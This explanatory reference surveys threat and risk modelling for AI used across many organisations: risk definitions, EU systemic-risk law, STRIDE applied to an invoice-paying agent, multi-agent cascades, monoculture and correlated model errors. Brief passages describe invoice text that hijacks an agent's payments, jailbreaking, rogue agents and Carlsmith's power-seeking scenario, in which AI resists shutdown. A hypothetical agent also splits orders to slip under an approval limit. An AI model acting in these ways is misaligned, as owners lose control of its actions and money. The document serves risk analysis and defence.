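# Threat modelling for AI in use across whole societies

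## What is a threat model, and what changes at the scale of a society?

A threat model is a structured account of how a particular danger could lead to harm. Security engineers write threat models for software, and researchers and regulators now write them for AI. These usually cover one AI system with one owner, such as a chatbot together with its tools, its users and the company that runs it. But the same few AI models now run in thousands of organisations, where they affect people and one another, and some of the resulting dangers do not arise from any single system alone. Analysts of these dangers take most of their vocabulary from older safety engineering.

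### Hazard, pathway and harm

A pharmacist asks an AI assistant for the dose of a children's medicine. The assistant misplaces a decimal point and gives ten times the right amount. The pharmacist prints the label without checking the figure against her reference book, a parent measures out the dose, and the child ends up in hospital.

The *hazard*, or source of possible harm, is the assistant's tendency to get doses wrong. The *harm* is the poisoning. The *pathway* is the chain of causes between them, and someone could have stopped it at each link. *Severity* is how bad the harm is, from a day of nausea to a death. *Likelihood* is the probability that the chain runs to its end. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant gets one dose in 1,000 wrong, the pharmacist misses one wrong dose in 20, and people further along catch only half of those she misses. Multiplying the three rates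 gives one poisoned child for every 40,000 questions. The multiplication works only because each rate after the first is conditional on the step before it. The pharmacist's one in 20, for example, is her rate of missing doses that are already wrong.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to them. It criticises published estimates for AI because most only measure what a model can do. A capability score is an input to a risk model, where it serves as a proxy for the hazard. In the pharmacy, the owner could use the assistant's excellent mark on a dosing exam to judge how often it errs, but would still not know whether anybody checks its answers.

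The standard definition of risk behind all this comes from two engineering consultants. According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*. The risk is the whole list of these triplets:

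R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Without the probabilities, the list describes only the hazard. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The ship is a safeguard, and so is awareness of the hazard. A pharmacist who knows that the assistant can make decimal errors runs a smaller risk than a colleague who does not.

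Many people shorten the definition to "probability times consequence". Kaplan and Garrick object because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent, smaller harm. If dosing errors poison one patient every day in one country, and in another each day carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning a thousand patients at once, both countries average one patient a day. Yet hospitals can cope with the first pattern and perhaps not with the second. Kaplan and Garrick therefore keep the full curve, which shows the probability of reaching at least each level of damage. For harm on the scale of a society, the high-damage end of the curve matters most, and an average hides it.

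They also answer a critic who distrusts every such list because the worst scenario may be one that nobody thought of. They add a category called "other" and give it its own probability. The fact that no such scenario has happened yet is always evidence about that probability. This evidence can be strong for a reactor design with decades of operation behind it, but it is much weaker for AI systems that their developers replace every few months.

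### With an adversary or without one

In security work, a threat model usually includes an attacker. The analyst asks who the attacker is, what they want and what they can reach. A security engineer looking at the pharmacy would worry about someone planting a false dosing table on a website that the assistant consults. Touzet and colleagues follow this usage, treating threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling in which the pathway usually includes someone who means to do harm, such as a cyber criminal or a terrorist group.

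Writers on catastrophic risk use the term "threat model" more broadly. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) uses it to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Following an earlier scheme by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, he sorts the harms into misuse, accidents and systemic harms. Only misuse requires a malicious person. Systemic harms result from the actions of many agents, not from a single acute event. Bales's "polycrisis", in which separate harms from AI make one another worse, depends partly on systemic harms.

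His standard of proof is lower than a forecaster's. He compares his exercise to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to deserve attention without having to show that any of them will occur. He also assumes, without arguing for either point, that no single actor will dominate the world and that change will stay slow enough for people to follow. A reader who rejects those assumptions learns little from the model about how worried to be.

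The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out commitments for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It notes that many people use "threat modelling" and "risk modelling" interchangeably, and it uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

Assuming an adversary gives the analyst a way to look for threats that isn't available for accidents, which is to ask what a clever opponent would try next. But requiring an adversary excludes harms that nobody intends, such as those from a misplaced decimal point or from a market that crashes while every trader in it is trying to make money. AI used across a society produces many such harms, so the wider sense of "threat model" is the useful one here, though without Bales's restriction to catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential. A *risk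 model* is a threat model in this sense with added estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is.

### How far the harm spreads, and how many systems cause it

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) observed that most research papers on societal-scale risk had assumed that the harm would come from one very powerful system going wrong. Those papers had studied the misalignment of a single advanced system, meaning a mismatch between its goals and what people want. *TASRA* argued that interactions between several systems, or the misuse of a well-behaved one, can also harm a whole society. A harm of either scale, large or small, can come from one system or from several, which gives four kinds of case.

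| | Local harm | Societal harm |
|---|---|---|
| **One system** | An assistant gives one pharmacist a wrong dose, and a child falls ill. | An AI agent with access to the controls of a national power grid cuts off a country's electricity. |
| **Many systems** | The purchasing agents of two hospitals bid against each other for the same gloves, and both hospitals overpay. | Trading algorithms from many companies react to one another, and share prices collapse across the market. |

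The "flash crash" of 2010 is a precedent for the last cell. In Critch and Russell's account, stock-trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people reversed the damage. These programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, so the case shows that the pathway exists but not how often modern systems would follow it. Critch and Russell classify the crash under "diffusion of responsibility" because no single company was primarily responsible. Each algorithm could have passed an inspection that checked it only against its own owner's instructions.

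Developers can build many systems on one general-purpose model. If 5,000 pharmacies use assistants built on the same model, they are using one model but 5,000 systems, each with its own owner, settings and staff. The boundary between local and societal harm is not sharp. Critch and Russell count harms to individuals as societal once they are widespread enough, so the same wrong dose falls into one cell if it occurs in one pharmacy and another if it occurs in all 5,000. This reference mainly covers the bottom-right cell, which combines many systems with societal harm.

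### Before release and during operation

Developers usually assess a system before release in a test setting, one copy at a time. *Operation* is the period after release, when the system is in use and its surroundings keep changing. The invented pharmacy figures show how much can change while the model stays the same.

The first change is the number of copies in use. If a pharmacy's AI assistant answered ten questions a day and its errors poisoned a child about once in eleven years, the owner could reasonably call it safe. Across 5,000 such pharmacies, the same error rate would lead to more than one child being poisoned every day.

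People's reliance on the assistant changes too. After a year of good answers, the pharmacists may check less. If they go from missing one wrong dose in 20 to missing one in two, the harm rises tenfold, to twelve or thirteen children a day. A test of the model alone would not detect this, because it doesn't measure how well the pharmacists check.

The effects of connections between systems are harder to calculate. Suppose a pharmacy chain links the assistant to its dispensing machines, and then to an ordering agent that treats larger doses as higher demand. The wrong dose then affects the chain's orders as well as the patient, and the wholesaler's software reacts to those orders. None of these links existed when the developer tested the assistant.

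Kaplan and Garrick remark that risk is relative to the observer. A man who does not know about the rattlesnake in his mailbox sees no risk in reaching for his letters. Similarly, a pharmacy owner may not know how many other pharmacies depend on the same AI model.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* covers much of this. Its list of possible sources of risk includes the numbers of business users and end-users, access to tools and other AI systems, and interactions with other AI systems. A developer can estimate these before release but can observe them only afterwards. The developer may not fully understand the model itself before release either. A passage in the preamble of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, says that the full range of a model's capabilities could become better understood once it is on the market (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* page).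 Touzet and colleagues think laboratory work is unlikely to give certainty about how systems behave in other environments or how they interact with users and with each other.

EU law calls the work that follows "post-market monitoring". Under the Act's definitions, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a post-market monitoring system covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its AI systems, so that it can spot the need for corrective or preventive action. Full risk assessment is tied to specific events. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say developers must carry out the Code's risk management process at major deployment decisions, such as before they release a new model or significantly update an existing one. A customer base can grow from 50 pharmacies to 5,000 without either event, so the provider has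 to detect that change through monitoring.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" is confusing because EU law uses it in two ways. The older sense is financial. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which established the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system as a whole, now defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously damage the wider economy and the internal market. The regulation does not limit where the disruption can start, since any type of financial intermediary, market or infrastructure may matter to some degree.

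Researchers in other fields define systemic risk more generally. The study of dynamical systems treats a system as a set of connected components that work as a unit, and systemic risk as the risk of failures that cascade from one component to the next (Palumbo 2026, *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*). For example, a bank that cannot pay its debts can bring down its creditors, which can then bring down theirs. Failures can spread through a power grid in the same way. Below, unless the text refers to EU law, "systemic risk" means the risk that a whole system stops working because of how its parts are connected.

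The AI Act defines systemic risk by starting from the model. The definition on the European Commission's page covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through negative effects on such things as public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. All four can arise without a network of failing parts. Palumbo points out that under the Act even a provider with few customers can generate systemic risk.

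"Systemic" in the Act could mean risks *from* systems or risks *to* systems. Palumbo argues that it means both, because legislators would have had no reason to create a separate category if all that mattered was that a risk originated in a system. He admits that nobody has a unified theory of society as a connected system, and that other readings remain plausible.

The financial and AI Act senses of "systemic risk" cover different cases. Imagine 200 banks that each use a small credit-scoring model. The models come from different developers but learned from similar data, and in one bad week they all refuse new loans. A financial regulator would recognise a systemic risk at once, but the AI Act's definition barely applies because none of the models is close to the most advanced. Now imagine one group that uses one leading model to make a pathogen. The Act's definition clearly covers this case,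 although no network of connected parts has to fail for it to happen. Both senses apply when many banks rely on the same leading model for their decisions, and the Code provides for such cases by listing "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics of a systemic risk. However, it lists this only as a contributing characteristic. The essential ones include the link to high-impact capabilities, so a cascade among ordinary models, however large, does not qualify on that ground alone.

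## What does a threat model of one AI system leave out?

Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to pay its bills. The agent will read invoices that suppliers email, compare them with the company's orders and schedule the bank transfers. Before switching it on, the company asks a security engineer for a threat model. The engineer uses the usual method for a single AI system. The gaps in that method become visible only when many other companies buy the same agent.

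### How an engineer builds the model

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

The engineer starts by drawing the system and deciding where it ends. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* asks for a list of assets, which are the things worth protecting, and a diagram of the data flows and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a point where data or authority passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. The most important one here is where a supplier's email enters the text the agent works from. The suppliers, their software and the bank are outside the diagram. The assets are the company's money, its suppliers' bank details, its price agreements and its reputation for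 paying on time.

Next the engineer lists who or what could damage those assets. Many engineers use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form the name, and Microsoft builds its threat modelling tool around it. The engineer can use each category to identify a threat to the payment agent.

| STRIDE category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone uses another person's login details. | A fraudster submits invoices through a supplier's stolen account. |
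| Tampering | Someone maliciously changes data. | An intruder replaces a supplier's bank details. |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action, and nobody can prove otherwise. | A manager denies approving a payment, and the company has no log. |
| Information disclosure | Information reaches people who should not have it. | The agent quotes one supplier's prices in an email to another. |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose access to the system. | Thousands of fake invoices keep the agent from paying real ones. |
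| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights that they should not have. | Text hidden in an invoice gets the agent to make payments for the sender. |

Engineers go through the checklist at each trust boundary. For example, *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) is an audit of software that runs AI agents on a user's own computer. At every boundary, the auditors asked what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component handles the step between the two. This gave them specific code to inspect.

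STRIDE covers what an attacker might achieve, and ATT&CK covers what attackers have done before. ATT&CK is a public knowledge base kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics (goals, such as getting into a network) and techniques (ways to achieve them, such as sending a deceptive email). MITRE's *Get Started* page warns users not to limit themselves to ATT&CK, because it records only observed behaviour.

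After listing the threats, the engineer traces the pathways by which they could cause harm. In one pathway, a fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text, the agent treats the text as an instruction and changes a supplier's bank details, and the next payment goes to the fraudster. To block this, the engineer removes the agent's right to edit bank details and requires a person to approve any payment above €5,000.

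Other pathways start with a fault, such as a bad software update that stops the agent working. The engineer estimates that this will happen on one working day in 1,000, or about once every four years. Until the agent is running again, two clerks can make urgent payments by hand, and if money owed to the company arrives late, its bank will lend it enough for a few days. The owner accepts the remaining risk, which is sensible on these figures.

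### Adapting the method to AI

Threat modelling was developed for conventional software, which gives the same output for the same input. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that AI needs a different approach because the same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow instructions they find in their data, and a failure can spread from one component to the next in an agent with tools and memory. The guidance therefore tells teams to plan for accidents as well as attacks, including users relying on wrong answers or using the system for jobs its designers did not anticipate.

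Wide use also changes how teams rank risks. Like Kaplan and Garrick, Microsoft objects to reducing a risk to likelihood times impact. It adds that a one-in-a-million failure may occur thousands of times a day in a product with users around the world. Its guidance ranks risks by severity and uses likelihood to choose the response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. Since some failures will get through, the design should limit how much damage each can do.

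Other adaptations keep the old categories and widen them. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes "jailbreaking", or getting a model to ignore its restrictions. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organisation's list of agent threats to systems in which several agents work together. Later that year, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of ten main risks, including cascading failures, in which false signals spread through automated pipelines, and rogue agents that act against their owners' wishes.

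MAESTRO, a framework designed for agents, goes further towards covering groups of them. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent's technology into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the "agent ecosystem", the marketplace where agents meet users and other agents. Huang criticises STRIDE for not explicitly considering interactions between agents, and he mentions agents that compete for resources and cause harm inadvertently. Yet most of the threats he lists for the ecosystem layer begin with an attacker, who might impersonate an agent, post false ratings or corrupt the registry where users look agents up. *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released for open review in June, has ten layers, but its summary still starts from the compromised agent, which it compares to an insider threat with legitimate credentials.

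Some security researchers have noticed the gap. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, point out that OWASP's guide only partly covers goals that shift without malicious intent as agents pass a task along, and does not cover harm from combining agents that are each safe alone. But the field's definition of its subject makes the gap harder to close. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, excludes ordinary model errors, hallucinations and bias. That scope is reasonable for a review of attacks, but a company that relied only on such reviews would learn little about harm that involves no attacker.

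The developers of the most advanced models use another kind of single-system threat model, the capability threshold. Their safety frameworks name a dangerous ability, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must respond, for instance by tightening security or pausing deployment. This approach uses one measurement to represent the whole pathway to harm, because developers assume that someone will want to use the ability and that existing defences will not stop them.

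In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that most thresholds are qualitative and, like Touzet and colleagues, that capability tests do not measure risk. Developers who leave out how agents affect one another can overestimate or underestimate the risk. An agent that pays invoices would fall far below a threshold for biological weapons, and its test results would be the same whether it had one customer or 10,000.

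### The same agent in 10,000 companies

Suppose that 10,000 companies in one country now buy the payment agent. Each commissions the same threat model and accepts the same remaining risk. Rare errors become common at this scale, as they did across the 5,000 pharmacies, but Microsoft's guidance already allows for that. The harder problems come from seven assumptions that all 10,000 threat models share:

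- One owner controls the system.
- The engineer knows where the system ends.
- Harm begins with an attacker or a fault.
- Some event marks the beginning of the harm.
- One company's failure is independent of another's.
- The surroundings stay as they were at the time of the assessment.
- Somebody can stop the system.

The furniture maker controls its own agent's settings, but its timber merchant now uses the agent too, with settings the furniture maker cannot see. Whether an invoice goes through correctly depends on both companies' settings. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that deal with other organisations, starts from this problem. It aims to establish trust across organisations "without a common authority above them", and it requires that others can check which model and which instructions an agent is running. The furniture maker would then know whom it is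 dealing with, but the design would not give either company control over the result.

The diagram's boundary also causes problems. In the original diagram, invoices come in from outside and payments go out, but much of the outside now consists of other copies of the same agent. The furniture maker pays the timber merchant, the merchant pays a haulage firm, and the haulage firm buys its office desks from the furniture maker. A late payment can travel round this loop and leave the company that made it short of cash. None of the three companies' diagrams shows the loop. The engineer could add her company's direct suppliers to her diagram, but they have suppliers of their own, and she has no right to inspect any of their systems.

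If every company tells its agent to keep cash for as long as the contracts allow, and the contracts allow 45 days, the agents will move payments from about day 30 to day 44. No attacker is involved, and every agent works as instructed. But the companies are one another's customers, so they also get paid two weeks later. A small supplier whose main cost is wages cannot pass the delay on. If it sells €100,000 of goods a month, it has to find about €47,000 to cover the extra two weeks, and without reserves or a loan it may go bankrupt. None of the six STRIDE categories fits this harm, and there is no fault to repair.

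The squeeze can also build gradually. If the agents delayed payments by one more day each month, payments would take 14 months to move from day 30 to day 44, and no single month would look alarming. Companies usually write incident plans for events such as a break-in or an outage. Here, the first event anybody notices may be a supplier's bankruptcy, when the harm has already happened.

Whether agents fail independently matters most when failures are sudden. Suppose 10,000 companies each rely on an AI agent to make payments, and each agent stops working on one working day in 1,000. If the agents fail independently, about ten companies are unable to pay on an average day, and there are almost never more than 30. But all the agents run on one model, and a bad update could stop every one of them. If every failure had a shared cause like this, all the agents would work on 999 days out of 1,000,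 and on the other day all 10,000 companies would be unable to pay. Each company would have the same failure rate in both cases, so it couldn't tell from its own records which case it was in. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes.

When many systems fail together, they can also exhaust a safeguard they share. Every threat model included a short loan from the bank as a safeguard. A bank can help a few customers through a bad week, but it may be unable to help most of its customers in the same week.

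Meanwhile, the agent's success changes its surroundings. Suppliers discover that it pays sooner when an invoice includes the words "final notice". Hardly anybody would bother to find this out if only one customer used the agent, but with 10,000 customers, the firms that sell invoicing software have good reason to add the words to every invoice. The agent can then no longer tell which bills are urgent. At the furniture maker, the two clerks who could pay by hand move to other jobs, and the company sees no need to replace them, although the document on file still lists them as a safeguard.

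Any of the companies can switch off its own agent, but if it goes back to paying on day 30 while its customers still pay on day 44, it only runs short of cash sooner. The developer could withdraw the agent, but all 10,000 companies would then have the outage they wanted to avoid. It could instead change how the agent times payments, if it knew about the squeeze and the companies agreed to give up the benefit of paying later.

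A careful engineer at one company could deal with part of this. She could ask the developer how many customers depend on the same model, keep a second payment method that does not use that model, and repeat her assessment every six months. These steps would protect her employer from an outage and from out-of-date safeguards. The late payments would continue, because they result from what thousands of other companies do.

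### Many agents under one owner

If one organisation owned all the agents, several of the assumptions would hold again. The owner could see every agent's settings, draw a single diagram and switch everything off. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) examined this intermediate case for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They assume one organisation controls how all the agents are set up and deployed, and argue that agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group. They describe six ways such a group can fail.

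One thing a threat model of a single AI system leaves out is an error that cascades from one system to others. In one example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space across three states. Each of these later agents does its job properly with the figure it receives.

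Agents can also misunderstand one another when nobody has made a mistake. An agent that manages a city's power network reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand then causes a second, worse blackout.

Adding agents to check the work may not help. Five fraud-detection agents built on one model can all miss the same scheme, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity bias, in which agents in a discussion accept a claim because others have stated it confidently.

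The last two failure modes concern coordination. In the first, an agent may not anticipate what another will do. For example, one agent might order a large stock of games consoles while another raises their price by 250%, and customers stop buying. In the second, agents may have conflicting targets. A stock-keeping agent might split its purchases into orders of $9,999 to stay under an approval limit that a cash-flow agent has introduced. Both agents would meet their targets, but the company would lose its bulk discounts.

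Having a single owner can also increase the risk. A government that standardises on one model finds its agents easier to test and control, but any flaw in that model then affects every department. Reid and colleagues conclude that common ownership does not guarantee safety. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and they acknowledged in July 2025 that there was little data on real failures of agent systems, so their analysis shows that these failures are possible under one owner but not how common they are.

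The paper's scope is also much narrower than the example of the 10,000 companies. It excludes attackers and open markets in which separately owned agents deal with one another. It focuses on how agents affect other agents and leaves most of the human side for later work. It does warn that people who only supervise automated tasks may lose the skill to take over, as the furniture maker lost its two clerks. It also omits how severe each failure would be and what to do about it, since both depend on the organisation. The late-payment squeeze is outside this scope because it requires separate owners, and its severity depends on how many suppliers can survive the wait.

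### What single-system models still do well

One sufficiently capable AI system might harm a whole society by itself, and studying that system closely is the right way to start analysing this danger. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, sets out the best-known threat model of this kind. In this model, people become able to build AI systems that can plan, act and understand their own situation well enough to gain real power in the world. Companies and governments have strong incentives to use such systems, and systems with safe goals prove harder to build than ones that merely seem useful. Some systems then seek money, computing power or freedom from shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Finally, people fail to correct the problem before they lose control permanently.

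Carlsmith multiplies conditional probabilities for these steps, as in the pharmacy example. He estimated a roughly 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2070 and later raised this to more than 10%. These figures are his own judgements, and doubting one step can change the result considerably. His argument allows for several systems seeking power at the same time, but it does not depend on how they affect one another. To prevent one of the steps, a developer has to examine the system's own goals, abilities and access.

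Capability thresholds make more sense for risks where a single model's abilities can matter a great deal. Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to risks of this kind, catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control. Even for these risks, they insist that the harm depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

Sound controls on each system would also prevent some of the harm that groups of systems cause. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent had needed human approval for any order ten times the usual size, somebody could have caught the misread chart before the company spent anything. Identity checks like those *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* proposes would make it harder for a fraudulent agent to join a network of genuine ones. Giving each agent as few rights as possible, as Microsoft advises, limits the damage it can pass on to others. Companies can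 adopt all these measures now, before anybody maps the connections between their systems.

Such controls help much less when every agent already behaves as its owner wants. A manager at the furniture maker who reviewed a payment scheduled for day 44 would approve it, because it would be correct, within the contract and good for the company's cash balance.

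## How can many deployments fail at the same time?

A bad update could stop all 10,000 payment agents on the same morning, even at companies that have never dealt with one another. Such failures have a *shared cause*. In a *cascade*, each failure helps cause the next. For example, one large company stops paying its suppliers, who then run out of cash and miss their own payments to other firms.

Shared causes and cascades need different defences. Running half the companies on another model would limit the damage from a bad update, but would do little for a supplier whose customers have not paid. Larger cash reserves would slow a cascade, but a bad update would still stop every agent.

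### Why a shared error does not average out

Large groups can be more accurate than their members because individual errors cancel. If 100 traders misjudge the value of a share independently, some guess too high and others too low, and their average is close to the true value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of this benefit remains when the traders are AI agents with similar errors.

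Every trade can be split into two parts. One part is the agent's response to the gap between the share's price and its true value, and it pushes the price towards that value. The other part might be a reaction to a recent trend or a news story. It may be sensible from the agent's point of view, but it doesn't correct the price, so it counts here as the agent's error.

Suppose there are N agents. Each agent's error has variance σ², a measure of its typical size in squared units, and the errors of two different agents have an average correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together exactly. The variance of the sum of all the errors consists of N variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of agents, which average ρσ². Taking the average instead of the sum divides all this by N²:

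Var(average error) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks, but ρσ² stays the same because it does not contain N. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² the floor. They measured a variance σ² of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010, which implies a correlation ρ of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if errors were independent |
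|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.00021 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0000021 |

With 100 agents, the variance is about 48 times what independent agents would produce. Adding more of these agents never averages out errors better than about two independent ones would. Ross and colleagues checked their curve only with samples of two to eight models, so the row for 100 is an extrapolation. It may be too optimistic because a hundred real agents would run on a handful of models, and two copies of one model probably make more similar errors than two different models do.

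The formula also applies to breakdowns if a working agent counts as 0 and a failed one as 1. Among the 10,000 payment agents, about ten fail on an average day, whatever the correlation. If they fail independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is about 3. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 100. Because the count cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation that large around an average of ten means many days with few or no failures and a rare day with a very large number.

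### What AI traders did in simulated markets

The variance figures come from an experiment with seven language models. Ross and colleagues gave each model 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario, removed the part of the averages that the price gap explained, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

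Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated errors. There was no detectable difference in correlation between pairs from the same company and pairs from different companies. Seven models, some of them small, are limited evidence for a claim about AI in general. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the comparisons are not independent.

The researchers then simulated a market in a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each simulation, AI traders all running the same model competed with "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. With all three models tested, prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced noise traders.

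When every trader in the market was an AI, the average gap between price and value was about 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on general tests, but it traded most cautiously against wrong prices and so corrected them least.

The traders' agreement helped because they agreed on accurate information. In the last experiment, every trader read eight pieces of market commentary in every round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. Each additional AI trader now made prices less accurate. The average gap between price and fair value was five to seven times as large in a market of only AI traders as in a market of only noise traders.

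When Ross and colleagues ran the same markets with vague, mixed commentary, every trade moved the price in the right direction. With the false commentary, only 68% of trades did so for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, which is worse than chance.

This reversal matters for threat modelling because the models were the same in both markets. Testing one trader with accurate information would not have revealed it. But the experiment was extreme, because the commentary was consistent, uncontradicted and explicit about what the traders should do. It is also weak evidence for the title's suggestion that better models are riskier, since each market contained only one model and the researchers tried only three. The shared cause was the commentary, and it might have misled a mix of models from different companies just as badly.

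### Monoculture

A *monoculture* forms when many organisations rely on the same or very similar models. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made the best-known argument against it in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) restates their argument that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to every decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

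Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers whose human recruiters each independently reject qualified people 20% of the time. The chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five employers switch to the same software, which makes this mistake only 10% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but her chance of being rejected everywhere rises to one in ten.

No employer has a reason to switch back, because it would then make more mistakes. Ross and colleagues describe the same problem among companies that choose AI models. Each company wants the most capable model available, although they might be safer as a group if they used a wider variety of models.

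Training a separate model for each employer may not help. Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors that come from random choices during training from errors that come from gaps in the data. Retraining with new random choices can change which people a model wrongly rejects, but it cannot fill a gap in the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path, and the training data consist of 1,000 randomly chosen records. The data have a 37% chance of including no such applicant, in which case every model trained on them may reject applicants with that career path.

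The chance that five separate sets of 1,000 records all lack such a person is about 0.7%. The chance is the same for a single pooled set of 5,000, so the improvement comes from the extra data, not from having five models. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A company that worries about monoculture might buy its models from several developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how much variety this gives. They used two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71, where each model had answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both had chosen the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

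On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

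One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their measure. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two models can pick the same one without sharing any particular flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by estimating how strongly each question's wrong answers attract other models. With this correction, the paper's 38 models still shared more errors on average than expected by chance.

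They also found a way to predict which pairs of models fail together. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together, which indicates how many patterns of text the two share. Pairs with less in common by this measure made fewer of the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. The correlation between how different two models' answers were and how often they failed together averaged a modest −0.22 and was negative on all ten tests. Shared failure above chance was about half as high in the fifth of pairs with the least in common as in the fifth with the most.

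The claim that better models make more similar errors may not hold for every task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs, but that the stronger models' failures are more distinct. On its scale, where independent failures would score 0, one pair of weaker models scored 2.40 and the least similar pair scored 0.80. Perhaps strong models avoid the simple coding errors that weaker ones share, whereas on a multiple-choice test every model chooses from the same few wrong answers.

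Mixing models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one study in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models brought less than half the gain in reliability expected if the models failed independently, and the gain depended mainly on which models the researchers combined. A buyer therefore needs to know how often particular models fail together on the intended task.

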